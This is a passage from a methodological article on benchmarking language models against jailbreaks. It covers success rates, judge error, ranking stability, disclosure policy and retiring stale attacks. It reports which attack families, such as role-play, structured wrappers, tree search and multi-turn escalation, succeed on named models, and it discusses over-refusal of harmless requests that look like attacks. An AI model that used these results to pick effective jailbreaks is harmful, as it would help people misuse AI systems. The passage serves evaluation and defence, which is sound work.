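Here $S_a$ is the set of prompts that attack $a$ breaks and $P$ is the full set of prompts. AutoAttack scores image classifiers this way. The success rates in the example aren't enough to tell which model has the lower union. With one attack per family, A's union could range from 40%, if role-play breaks every prompt that the other attacks break, to 55%, if no two attacks break the same prompt. B's could range from 30% to 75%. The builder needs the result for each prompt to find out which is lower.

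*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* reports the share of prompts broken by at least one configuration of an attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best of 36 configurations of a cipher-based attack broke 17% of the prompts, and all 36 together broke 43%. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 81% and 100%. Once a model reaches 100%, the combined score can't show that a later model is worse, so it can stop distinguishing between models as a suite grows.

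Part of the increase may come from making more attempts. With one round of rewriting, three templates for another attack broke 19%, 17% and 24% of the prompts on Mistral 7B, and together they broke 48%. If each template had broken prompts at random, together they would have broken 49%. The templates may suit different prompts, or any further attempt may have a new chance of success, even with the same template. Running one template three times would help distinguish these explanations.

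The union also accumulates the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, independently each time, then a perfectly safe model facing eleven attacks will appear to fail on 43% of prompts.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1. They used requests from AdvBench and the same GPT-4o judge for every model.

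Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%, and six attacks never worked. The average for GPT-OSS-120B was only 9.13%, and half of the attacks never worked on it. The two most successful attacks on it had rates of 82% and 51.1%, and without them the average would be 5.0%. A benchmark builder who picked ten of the 30 attacks at random would have a 44% chance of missing both.

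GPT-OSS-120B looks about three times as robust as GPT-5.1 on the plain mean, but the two models look much more alike when judged by the most successful attack on each (82% and 94%).

The robustness ranking of two models can also depend on how the attacks search for a prompt. Fang and colleagues compared attacks that try several random candidates with attacks that revise the prompt based on the target's answers.

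| Search method | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidates | 45.0% | 50.9% |
| Revision using the target's answers | 71.5% | 26.8% |

A suite made up only of attacks that use random candidates would rank GPT-4 as slightly more robust than GPT-5.1, while a suite made up only of the second kind would rank GPT-5.1 as far more robust. But only five of the 30 attacks use random candidates, and two of those are variants of one design. Those two succeed 94% and 90% of the time on GPT-5.1, while the other three average 23.5%. GPT-5.1's apparent weakness to random candidates therefore comes mostly from a single design that appears twice in the suite.

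How robust a model looks also depends on how the attack presents the request. Formal structures such as code were the most effective presentation across the ten models, with a 66.0% success rate. They succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but 2.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial assistants to handle structured requests reliably, whereas a research model is freer to refuse suspicious ones. They did not test this explanation, and only three of their attacks use formal structures.

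Fang and colleagues also kept the settings from each original paper, so some attacks use far more tokens per request than others. This makes the averages for different kinds of attack harder to interpret, because one kind may succeed through a better mechanism or just by using more tokens. It does not affect a comparison of two models under the same attack.

### Single messages and whole conversations

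Cisco sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of the 15 proprietary models it tested and ran an average of 466 multi-turn attacks on each. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could rephrase a request after a refusal, split it into smaller tasks or escalate gradually. The table gives success rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
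| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning are practically tied on single-turn prompts, but on multi-turn attacks, Nova 2 Lite has the best result of all 15 models and Grok has the worst.

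Multi-turn attacks are often stronger than single-turn ones. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the same two Cisco researchers found in November 2025 that open-weight models were two to ten times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. Yet all three Nova models did better in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, by 26 to 35 points, so the multi-turn test can't be just a harder version of the single-turn one.

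Cisco's report does not establish why the two tests gave different results. They may have used different harmful requests, in which case some of the difference would come from the requests and not from the number of turns. Cisco also chose some prompts for their high success rates, which would put the models on which those prompts had already succeeded at a disadvantage.

Small differences in the multi-turn results mean little. GPT-5.2 scored 23.50% and GPT-5.4 scored 24.68%. With 466 independent attacks, a rate near 25% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. But Cisco's attacks were spread over about 97 conversations per model, with almost five attacks in each. If attacks in the same conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as large as 9 points.

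Cisco also divided the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Average success across the models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, and the best and worst models within each strategy were 80 to 89 points apart. Cisco concludes that developers should publish results for each strategy. There are good reasons to do so, but these gaps do not show that the models' ranking changes between strategies. The best and worst models are also 80 points apart in the overall results, so every strategy would show a similar gap even if the ranking stayed the same.

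Turning on reasoning halved Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn attack success rate and moved the model from last place to third from last, so a ranking has to specify each model's settings as well as its name.

### Three Claude models under matched attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Two attacks were common to all three models, tree search and one-shot persuasion. In tree search, another model writes candidate prompts, develops the promising ones and drops the rest. In one-shot persuasion, a model rewrites the request once as a persuasive appeal, with no feedback from the target. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

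| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, non-empty replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, non-empty replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Tree search was the stronger attack on all three models, and the models ranked in the same order under both attacks, but the gaps between them differed greatly. Under tree search, Fable 5.1 gave only 18 more harmful responses than Opus 4.8 out of 7,826. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a builder who used tree search alone would have called the two models equal. Persuasion accounted for 362 of Fable 5.1's 380 additional harmful responses in the combined results.

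Franco also ran a large set of static attacks, such as encodings and ciphers, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but not on Fable 5.1. These succeeded on 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Pooling all the attacks run on each model would give Opus 4.8 an attack success rate of only 1.96%, because 46,956 of its 66,954 attempts were static. Fable 5.1's rate would still be 8.19%, making it look more than four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, compared with 1.4 times on the shared attacks. Franco therefore restricts comparisons of the three models to the 15,652 attempts per model that used the shared attacks.

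The number of judges who must agree also changes the models' order. If one judge out of five were enough, Opus 4.8 would have the highest rate, at 10.39%, compared with 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five had to agree, the rate would be 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

Some of Fable 5's advantage comes from empty replies. It gave a non-empty reply to 56.1% of the prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only non-empty replies, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally robust under tree search. An empty reply still protects the public, so the rate over all attempts is the right one for deciding whether to deploy a model. The rate over non-empty replies is harder to compare across models because each model answered a different set of prompts.

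The choice of seeds also affects the ranking. On cybersecurity requests, the two shared attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. On criminal and economic requests, Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three models, at 13.52%. A suite restricted to cybersecurity would reverse the overall order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1.

Even with matched denominators, the comparison with Fable 5.1 is flawed because Franco tested that model in a later round, with a newer attacker model and a different model guiding the tree search. A better attacker could explain some of the increase in attack success from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Franco replies that a better attacker should raise success everywhere, but success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. This suggests that the models differ, but not by how much. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would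 settle that question. Franco also says that the gap under tree search disappears among non-empty replies, which doesn't match the 9.74% and 12.07% in the results.

### Interpreting the MLCommons results

In v1.0, structured wrappers succeeded 32.8% of the time on average across the eight models, almost as often as role-play and templates (35.7%) and far more often than encodings, direct overrides or perturbations. Maple and colleagues don't publish each model's results by category, so outsiders can't check whether weighting the categories differently would change the models' ranking.

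Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 may have negative resilience gaps because they really do resist the attacks, perhaps because they recognise the style of a jailbreak. GPT-OSS 120B, which had a small positive gap of 3.3 points, provides some independent support for this explanation. It also had a very low average in Fang and colleagues' tests, which used different attacks and a different judge. Fang and colleagues did not test the three models with negative gaps.

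The models may instead have misunderstood the disguised requests, which Maple and colleagues suggest as a reason for the low average of encodings. This explanation fits the negative gaps less well, because all three models are in the benchmark's larger size class, and we would expect larger models to misunderstand less often.

Judge error could also produce a negative gap, but only in a particular way. If $t$, the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and $f$, the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags, are the same for plain and attacked prompts, then

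$$\text{measured gap} = (t-f) \times \text{true gap}$$

With the error rates from the labelled sample (16.4% missed, 37.9% wrongly flagged), $t-f$ is about 0.46. Errors of this kind would shrink every gap by more than half but would not make a positive gap negative.

The measured gap between attacked and plain prompts can have the opposite sign from the true gap only if the judge's error rates differ between the two sets of responses. For example, a model might give harmful responses to 10% of plain prompts and 14% of attacked ones, a true gap of 4 points. If the judge flags 90% of the harmful responses to plain prompts and 5% of the safe ones, the measured rate is 13.5%. If it flags only 60% of the harmful responses to attacked prompts, which are harder to read, and 3% of the safe ones, the measured rate is 11.0%. The measured gap is then −2.5 points. The published error rates can't rule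 this out, because the labelled responses all came from jailbreak attacks and can't be used to measure the judge's accuracy on plain prompts.

The absolute rates are even less certain, because nobody knows how often the judge flagged safe responses in the benchmark itself. If it missed 16.4% of harmful responses there too, the true rate behind the measured 18.65% could be anywhere from zero, if every flag was a mistake, to 22.3%, if none was. The differences between categories are uncertain for the same reason. A judge that often mistakes fiction for harmful advice would overstate the success of role-play attacks, and one that can't decode disguised answers would understate that of encoding attacks.

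A small gap could also be due to chance. Each model answered only 264 plain prompts, so a baseline near the average of 11% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points, which is larger than the gap for GPT-OSS 120B. Comparing plain and attacked versions of the same seeds removes some of this noise, but not the noise from sampling only one reply to each plain prompt.

To distinguish these explanations, the builder can have people label each affected model's responses to plain and attacked requests without telling them which are which. If the gap stays negative under human labels, the judge was not the cause. The harmless requests used earlier to check whether a model can decode a cipher would then help show whether the model misunderstood the request or recognized the attack.

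### Checking whether a ranking is stable

An attack that is stronger on every model by the same amount raises all the scores and leaves the ranking alone. The ranking changes only when an attack suits some models better than others. We can write model $m$'s success rate under attack $a$ as

$$r_{ma} = \mu + M_m + A_a + I_{ma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_m$ is how weak the model is in general, $A_a$ is how strong the attack is in general, and $I_{ma}$ is the interaction between them. If a builder made two separate suites by drawing $n$ attacks for each from the same population, the expected correlation between their model scores would be approximately

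$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_I^2/n}$$

where $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_I$ are the standard deviations of $M_m$ and $I_{ma}$. Suppose these are 15 and 20 points. Suites of three attacks would then have a correlation of about 0.63, and suites of eleven about 0.86. Near-duplicates add little, because they tend to share the same interaction. Maple and colleagues describe v1.0 as a first run for estimating how much each part of the benchmark contributes to the variation in its results, so that later versions can sample the most variable parts more widely.

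A builder can test a ranking directly by leaving out one family at a time and calculating it again. For models A and B, with the remaining families weighted equally, the results are:

| Family left out | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 7.5% | 30% | A |
| Encoding | 25% | 22.5% | B |
| Structured format | 22.5% | 22.5% | Neither |

A ranking that depends this much on one attack family in effect measures robustness to that family. The builder should say so or report results for each family separately.

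Resampling measures the same instability more finely. The builder randomly draws a new suite from the existing attacks, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores, doing this thousands of times. The share of draws in which B beats A shows how firmly the data support that order, provided that the builder resamples the right units. If the builder draws eight individual attacks from the example suite, B looks safer about 97% of the time, because nearly every draw is mostly role-play. If the builder draws three whole families, again allowing repeats, A looks safer 74% of the time. Attacks in a family tend to succeed and fail together, so the builder should draw families first and then attacks within them. With only three families, even this estimate is very rough.

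Rank correlation shows how well two parts of a suite agree over a whole list of models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $N$ models without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation coefficient equals 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5 and the eight Cisco models whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. It would probably be higher for all 15 models, because the four remaining Claude models do well in both tests.

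Two parts of a suite can also disagree because each contains too few prompts. The builder should run the same attacks on two separate sets of seeds and calculate the correlation between those results too. If it is 0.95 for the same attacks on different seeds and 0.40 for different attacks, most of the disagreement comes from the attacks. Correlations across only eight models need particular care, since two unrelated rankings will have a correlation of 0.64 or more almost one time in twenty.

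Other people can run these checks only if the builder publishes the full matrix, with each model's success rate under each attack and the number of prompts and tries. Each column needs a label for the attack's family, but not the attack's name. Computing the per-prompt union also requires the result for every prompt. Each judge's verdict is worth keeping too, because it makes it possible to test stricter and looser rules without judging anything again. Franco did this and found that the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depended on the rule.

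### When a single ranking is defensible

If one model does at least as well as another in every attack family, neither reweighting the families nor comparing the models' worst families can reverse their order. Fang and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-3.5 Turbo come close to this. All 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only two did on GPT-OSS-120B.

A model can do better than another under every attack and still have a higher per-prompt union, which is the share of prompts broken by at least one attack. For example, three attacks might each break a different 20% of prompts on one model and the same 30% on another. The union is then 60% for the first model and 30% for the second. A builder who ranks models by union therefore has to compare the unions themselves, not the per-attack success rates.

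Franco's results also support ranking Fable 5 ahead of Opus 4.8 on the two shared attacks. The same attacker tested both models, and Fable 5 had the lower rate under both attacks and every judging rule. The ranking does not hold for every kind of harm, because Fable 5 was the weakest of the three models on misinformation. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is too uncertain to publish, because it depends on how many judges must agree and the two models faced different attackers.

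If neither model is better against every type of attack, a single ranking needs justifiable weights for each type. A company might reasonably give all the weight to single-turn attacks if its public chatbot has no memory of earlier messages, but not if it offers long conversations. The builder has to fix the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise, as with models A and B, the builder could easily choose weights that produce the preferred winner. The lead should also be larger than the combined uncertainty from the seeds, the attacks and the judge.

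Without such weights, the builder can publish a partial ranking that places one model above another only when that order holds across the checks. In the example, A and B would appear side by side, with a note that A is weaker against role-play and B is weaker against encodings and structured formats.

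## Publishing or withholding the attacks

A benchmark builder who publishes every model's result under every attack still has to decide whether to publish the attacks. If the prompts are public, outside researchers can repeat the test, read the responses and find mistakes. But developers can also train their models on the prompts, and people who want help with a crime can copy them.

Training on known attacks is a legitimate defence. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, paired with jailbroken versions from public collections, and testing on 100 other requests in the same format. A model could pass that test because it has learned to refuse harmful requests however they are presented, or because it has learned to recognise that one format. The same two explanations are possible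 when a model does well on a benchmark that runs only published attacks.

### The case for publishing

Chao and colleagues required anyone entering an attack in JailbreakBench to publish its prompts. The prompts go into a public archive, along with the model's responses, the judge's verdicts and the attack's settings. Many earlier results were impossible to repeat because researchers had withheld their prompts or code, or had used commercial models that later changed. The archive also lets the organisers read the submissions and flag any attack whose score comes largely from the judge's mistakes.

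Before releasing the prompts, Chao and colleagues shared them with leading AI companies. They also gave three reasons to expect little harm from publication. The code for most attacks was already public, so malicious users could make their own prompts. Search engines could supply most of the information the attacks drew out, since the models had learned it from the web. And developers could make models safer by training on the prompts.

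The second reason is weaker for a model that can adapt information to a user's situation or correct their mistakes, which a search engine can't do. The third is sound, but it also explains how a public benchmark loses its value. After the release, Chao and colleagues found that the gradient-based strings succeeded only about 5% of the time on GPT models from 2023–24, probably because of safety patches. They don't give before-and-after rates for each model, so the size of the fall is unclear. OpenAI may have blocked those strings or made its models resist the whole technique, and rerunning the same strings can't show which.

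### What MLCommons withholds

MLCommons publishes its methods and summary results for v1.0 but keeps the materials that someone would need to rerun the benchmark.

| Material | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The taxonomy and the number of attacks | Identities, settings, code, finished prompts, and which attack went with which seed |
| Judge | Stages, scoring rules and error rates | Component models, their prompts, thresholds, and the rule for combining their outputs |
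| Results for each model | Overall grade and resilience gap | Results by hazard or attack category |
| Results pooled over the eight models | Results by hazard and by attack category | Results for individual attacks |

Maple and colleagues withhold the attacks to avoid helping people misuse models and to stop developers from training on the test. Misuse is a particular concern with downloadable models, because a developer can't patch the copies that people already have. Since nobody can take back a published result, the team treated each release as irreversible and considered the worst harm that could realistically follow.

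The judge needs protection too. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, point out that a developer with a copy of the judge could block every response it flags. The system would then get a perfect score, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

MLCommons withholds each model's results by category mainly out of concern for accuracy. The judge returns only "harmful" or "not harmful", so any margin of error would leave out the judge's own uncertainty. Maple and colleagues plan to publish these results once they can calculate proper margins, but they expect to keep those for indiscriminate weapons pooled across models, because attackers are held back partly by a lack of specialised knowledge. They expect to publish each model's results for child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts said that organisations responding to such abuse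 would find them useful.

MLCommons left closed models out of its tests partly to control who retained the prompts. A company that hosts its own model could record every attack sent to it, so the attacks will be harder to keep secret when later versions of the benchmark include closed models.

### Controlled review

MLCommons keeps the attacks, prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Maple and colleagues report one such review so far, in which an MLCommons member organisation examined the attack code. This is better than no review, but a member is not a fully independent auditor.

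Outsiders who can't see the attacks have to trust that they work as their sources describe, differ from one another and are in the right categories. Nor can outsiders rerun the benchmark to check whether the scores repeat, or add another model. Two of the eight target models come from Google, and one of the benchmark's authors works at Google DeepMind. A public record of which organisations have seen the attacks would help readers judge whether any developer had an advantage.

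MLCommons could also publish a cryptographic hash of the attack files before testing. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone edited the files, and publishing it wouldn't reveal the attacks. An auditor could later recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the attacks after seeing the results, though this wouldn't show that the attacks were good.

### How long public benchmarks last

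Maple and colleagues support their policy with BenchRisk, McGregor and colleagues' system for scoring the reliability of benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions. One of the five qualities they score is longevity, which is how well a benchmark guards against losing its value over time.

Each failure has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. A precaution that reduces the severity by a share $m_s$ and the likelihood by a share $m_l$ earns

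$$\text{points} = s - s(1-m_s)(1-m_l)$$

For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 0.7 and leaves the severity unchanged, so it earns $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.56$ points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points for each quality and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark that the jailbreak benchmark builds on, scored 75 for longevity. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52, and the public version scored 9. No other benchmark scored above 28. The median was 5.5, and six benchmarks scored zero.

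These scores measure precautions, not how long the benchmarks remained useful. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models caught up with human performance, but only seven benchmarks had suitable data, which they call far too few to draw conclusions. The severities and reductions are expert estimates. The 26 benchmarks include neither HarmBench nor JailbreakBench, and some of the BenchRisk team also worked on AILuminate and the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. BenchRisk therefore gives good reasons to expect public tests to lose their usefulness quickly, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a public set of jailbreak attacks would do so.

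### Gated datasets and private prompts

Some builders publish their prompts with restrictions. One example is SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2025) lists 440 plain requests and 8,800 rewritten ones, made by applying 20 changes such as misspelling, translation and role-play. Users must accept a licence that forbids sharing the data and lets the builders demand its deletion. The dataset has dated versions, so readers can tell which prompts a score refers to. The March 2025 version dropped the impersonation category because its definition was ambiguous and most models complied with its requests.

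The licence makes careless copying less likely but doesn't keep the prompts secret. The dataset card recorded 1,129 downloads in a month, and PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for testing AI systems, can load the dataset with a single function. The licence prohibits training for harmful purposes but doesn't expressly prohibit training a model to refuse these prompts. Deleting the files wouldn't remove what a model had already learned from them. AIMS's *SORRY-Bench*, an entry in a Stanford collection of benchmark data, lists the benchmark as saturated, though this could be because models have become safer rather than because they trained on it.

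Scale AI publishes only part of FORTRESS, its benchmark for national security and public safety. Scale Labs' *Fortress* describes more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts, 500 of them public. Researchers can examine the public prompts, and withholding the rest should keep those out of training data.

A split like this also helps detect whether a model has trained on the public prompts. If the builder divides the prompts at random and a model does much better on the public half, it has probably trained on that half or on something very similar. But *FORTRESS* (2025) gives results for 26 models on the public set only, and the leaderboard shows one risk score per model, so readers can't make this comparison unless Scale publishes the public and private scores separately.

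The builder has to keep some attacks private, as well as some prompts. If every prompt uses the same published attack, a model that has learned to recognise that attack will do well on both the public and the private prompts.

### Testing whether a model has learned the look of an attack

A model that has learned what an attack looks like may refuse harmless requests presented in the same way. This is one possible cause of the negative resilience gaps in MLCommons v1.0. To test for it, the builder applies the attack to harmless requests and calculates how much the refusal rate rises:

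$$\text{appearance effect} = \text{refusal rate}_{\text{harmless, transformed}} - \text{refusal rate}_{\text{harmless, plain}}$$

The plain requests are necessary because some models refuse many harmless requests even when no attack is applied. JailbreakBench has a harmless request on the same topic as each of its 100 harmful ones. Vicuna 13B v1.5 refused 9% of these harmless requests, while Llama 2 7B Chat refused more than 60%. FORTRESS pairs its prompts similarly. In its published table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score but refused 21% of the harmless requests, compared with about 7% for o3. These pairs identify models that refuse whole topics. To find out whether a model refuses a style of prompt, the builder has to apply the attack to the harmless requests.

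*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a harm detector trained on plain requests flagged 78% of harmless requests placed in a jailbreak template. After further training that included harmless requests in the template, it flagged none of them. Both versions flagged every harmful request in the template, so a test with only harmful requests would have given them the same score.

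But the second detector might work only on that template. To check whether a model's resistance extends beyond the template, the builder writes new attacks in the same family and keeps them private. The new and published attacks should work about equally well on a model that predates the published ones. A difference on a current model is then unlikely to come from one set being weaker.

Suppose the builder tests one published and one unpublished role-play attack, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests.

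| Result | Published attack | Unpublished attack |
|---|---|---|
| Older model: harmful responses to harmful requests | 60% | 58% |
| Current model: harmful responses to harmful requests | 6% | 34% |
| Current model: refusals of plain harmless requests | 4% | 4% |
| Current model: refusals of transformed harmless requests | 52% | 10% |

The current model appears 54 points more robust than the older one against the published attack, but only 24 points more robust against the unpublished attack. The other 30 points appear to be specific to the published attack, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points if the results are independent. On harmless requests, the published attack raises refusals by 48 points and the unpublished one by only 6, which may explain the difference.

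One attack of each kind isn't enough for a firm conclusion, because the new attack might happen to suit the current model. The builder should use several of each and read the responses, since a model that misunderstands a prompt may give a useless answer without refusing.

If a model refuses more harmless requests under both published and unpublished attacks, it has probably learned to treat the whole attack family as suspicious. That may be a reasonable defence. Maple and colleagues suggest that refusing prompts with known jailbreak features could improve resilience with little loss of useful work, and they may test such refusals separately in future. The loss depends on the family, because few people have an innocent reason to use an elaborate cipher but many write fiction or send structured data. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model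 refused 17.5% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that a builder could use for a first check before testing harmless requests with the suite's own attacks.

### Why withhold attacks that are already public?

MLCommons takes all its attacks from existing work, so a skilled attacker can rebuild them from the same papers. Withholding the suite would do little to stop such an attacker.

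Withholding the attacks protects the benchmark better than publishing them. A developer who doesn't know which twelve attacks MLCommons chose has to defend against many more, which is what the benchmark should encourage. Withholding the exact wording and settings also helps, since a model can learn to refuse one version of an attack and still comply with another.

Withholding the finished prompts also keeps them from less skilled attackers. A paper may describe an attack without giving the settings that make it work, but MLCommons has already found settings that work. If it published the prompts with each model's results, an attacker could see which prompt to use on which model. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning, so benchmark builders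 can't assume that only researchers would use this information.

Developers still need to know about the weaknesses a benchmark reveals. According to AI Frontiers, researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Maple and colleagues propose telling developers how the safeguards failed and what kind of harm resulted, while keeping the test prompts private. A developer can then work on the general weakness, and the benchmark's builder can use the private prompts to check whether the fix works.

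## Adding new attacks and retiring old ones

An attack suite starts to go out of date as soon as its builder freezes it. Fang and colleagues describe a "growing coverage gap" between releases, as papers and code that appear after a benchmark's cutoff date introduce attacks that the benchmark doesn't run.

Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, 12 come from papers posted by the end of 2024 and 18 from papers posted in 2025. A suite frozen at the end of 2024 would have missed those 18, including two that succeed at least 90% of the time on GPT-5.1 and the only two that succeed more than half the time on GPT-OSS-120B. Even their system, which is designed to keep up with new attacks, lags behind. The newest attack in the July 2026 version of their paper dates from December 2025.

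As developers patch the attacks already in the suite, failure rates bunch near zero. Suppose one model fails on 3 of 1,000 prompts and another fails on 7. Two equally robust models would split ten failures at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so the benchmark can't rank the first two. In Franco's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were 0.13 percentage points apart under static attacks, but about 3 points apart under the two stronger attacks.

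Age alone is a poor reason to retire an attack. Six of the 30 attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, including one from November 2023 and one from June 2025. An attack from October 2024 succeeded against it 78% of the time.

### Testing whether an attack has gone stale

| Sign of staleness | How to check | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| No success on any current target | Run all the seeds on every target, and have people read the responses that the judge flagged | Broken code, or targets that can't follow the attack |
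| Similar scores on every model | Compare the spread of scores with the spread expected by chance | Too few prompts, or targets that are too alike |
| Duplication of another attack | Compare which prompts each attack breaks, on several models | Some seeds that are easy for every attack |
| Responses that the judge can't score | Compare the judge with human labels for that attack | A weak judge, which the builder may be able to replace |

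If an attack fails on all 264 MLCommons seeds for each of eight targets, a total of 2,112 failures, its average success rate is probably below 0.14%, assuming the trials are independent. An attack that no longer works may still score above zero, because a judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses would report about 42 successes. People therefore have to read the reported successes. The choice of judge can also determine whether an attack appears to work at all, as with the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

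An attack that current models can't decode may work on later, more capable ones. Maple and colleagues cite evidence of such a capability threshold. Retiring a cipher because small models can't read it could therefore remove a useful test of later models.

To check whether an attack tells models apart, the builder compares the variance of its scores across models with the variance expected from sampling alone. If the attack's average success rate is $\bar r$ and each model receives $n$ prompts, the second figure is about

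$$\frac{\bar r(1-\bar r)}{n}$$

When an attack has an average success rate of 30% on 264 prompts, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.8 points across models. An attack whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points therefore provides little evidence that the models differ, even though it works well on all of them.

Two attacks may be duplicates if they break many of the same seeds. Suppose one attack breaks 60 of the 264 seeds on a model and another breaks 50. If the two were unrelated, they would have about 11 broken seeds in common. Having 45 in common suggests that they exploit the same weakness, although some of the overlap may come from seeds that nearly every attack breaks. The builder should therefore compare this overlap with the overlap between attacks from different families, and repeat the check on other models.

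If the judge can't score an attack, the builder should suspend it and look for a better judge. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute many judging errors to material the attack adds to a response, such as a story around the answer. Their system extracts the parts relevant to the original question and judges only those. On 330 responses from 11 attack methods, excluding obvious refusals, it agreed with human labels 97.27% of the time. All the responses came from GPT-4o mini, so a builder would need to check the system on newer models before using it to bring back a suspended attack.

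### Testing the whole suite

A suite can lose its ability to rank the best models even if every attack in it still works on something. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation and propose an index for it. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores, and $\text{SE}$ is the standard error of that difference, the index is

$$S = e^{-(\Delta/\text{SE})^2}$$

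Akhtar and colleagues' saturation score approaches 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable. Among 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they call high saturation. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept it private. This is weak evidence that secrecy fails to keep a suite useful, but it suggests that a builder shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

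The index is sensitive to how the builder calculates the standard error. Suppose the safe-response rates of the five most robust models range from 97% to 99% on 3,000 attacked prompts. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of prompts with its square root, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their comparison. Their method gives an index of 0.57, or moderate saturation, whereas using all 3,000 prompts gives an index of practically zero. In a jailbreak suite, the right value probably lies between the two, because the 3,000 prompts reuse a few hundred seeds. Resampling whole seeds would give a better standard error than either method.

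### What removing an attack does to the scores

Dropping an attack that scores the same on every model can't change the order of their means. If a model averages $m$ over $K$ attacks and the builder removes one that scored $c$ on every model, the new average is

$$m' = \frac{Km - c}{K-1}$$

Retiring an attack that scores the same on every model, including one that scores zero on all of them, doesn't change the models' order. Every model's total drops by the same amount, and the builder then divides every total by the same number. Going from eleven attacks to ten this way makes the differences between the models' average scores 10% larger.

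The grades can still change, because MLCommons divides each model's rate by that of a reference model. Suppose the reference model averages 8% over eleven attacks and another model averages 11.6%. The ratio of 1.45 earns the second model a "Good". If the builder drops an attack that scored 30% on both, the averages become 5.8% and 9.8%, the ratio rises to 1.68, and the grade falls to "Fair". Dropping an attack that scored zero on both would have left the ratio unchanged.

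An attack that still breaks some models is different, because removing it can reverse the order:

| Attack | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 20% | 10% |
| Third | 20% | 10% |
| Fourth | 0% | 40% |
| Mean of all four | 15% | 17.5% |
| Mean without the fourth | 20% | 10% |

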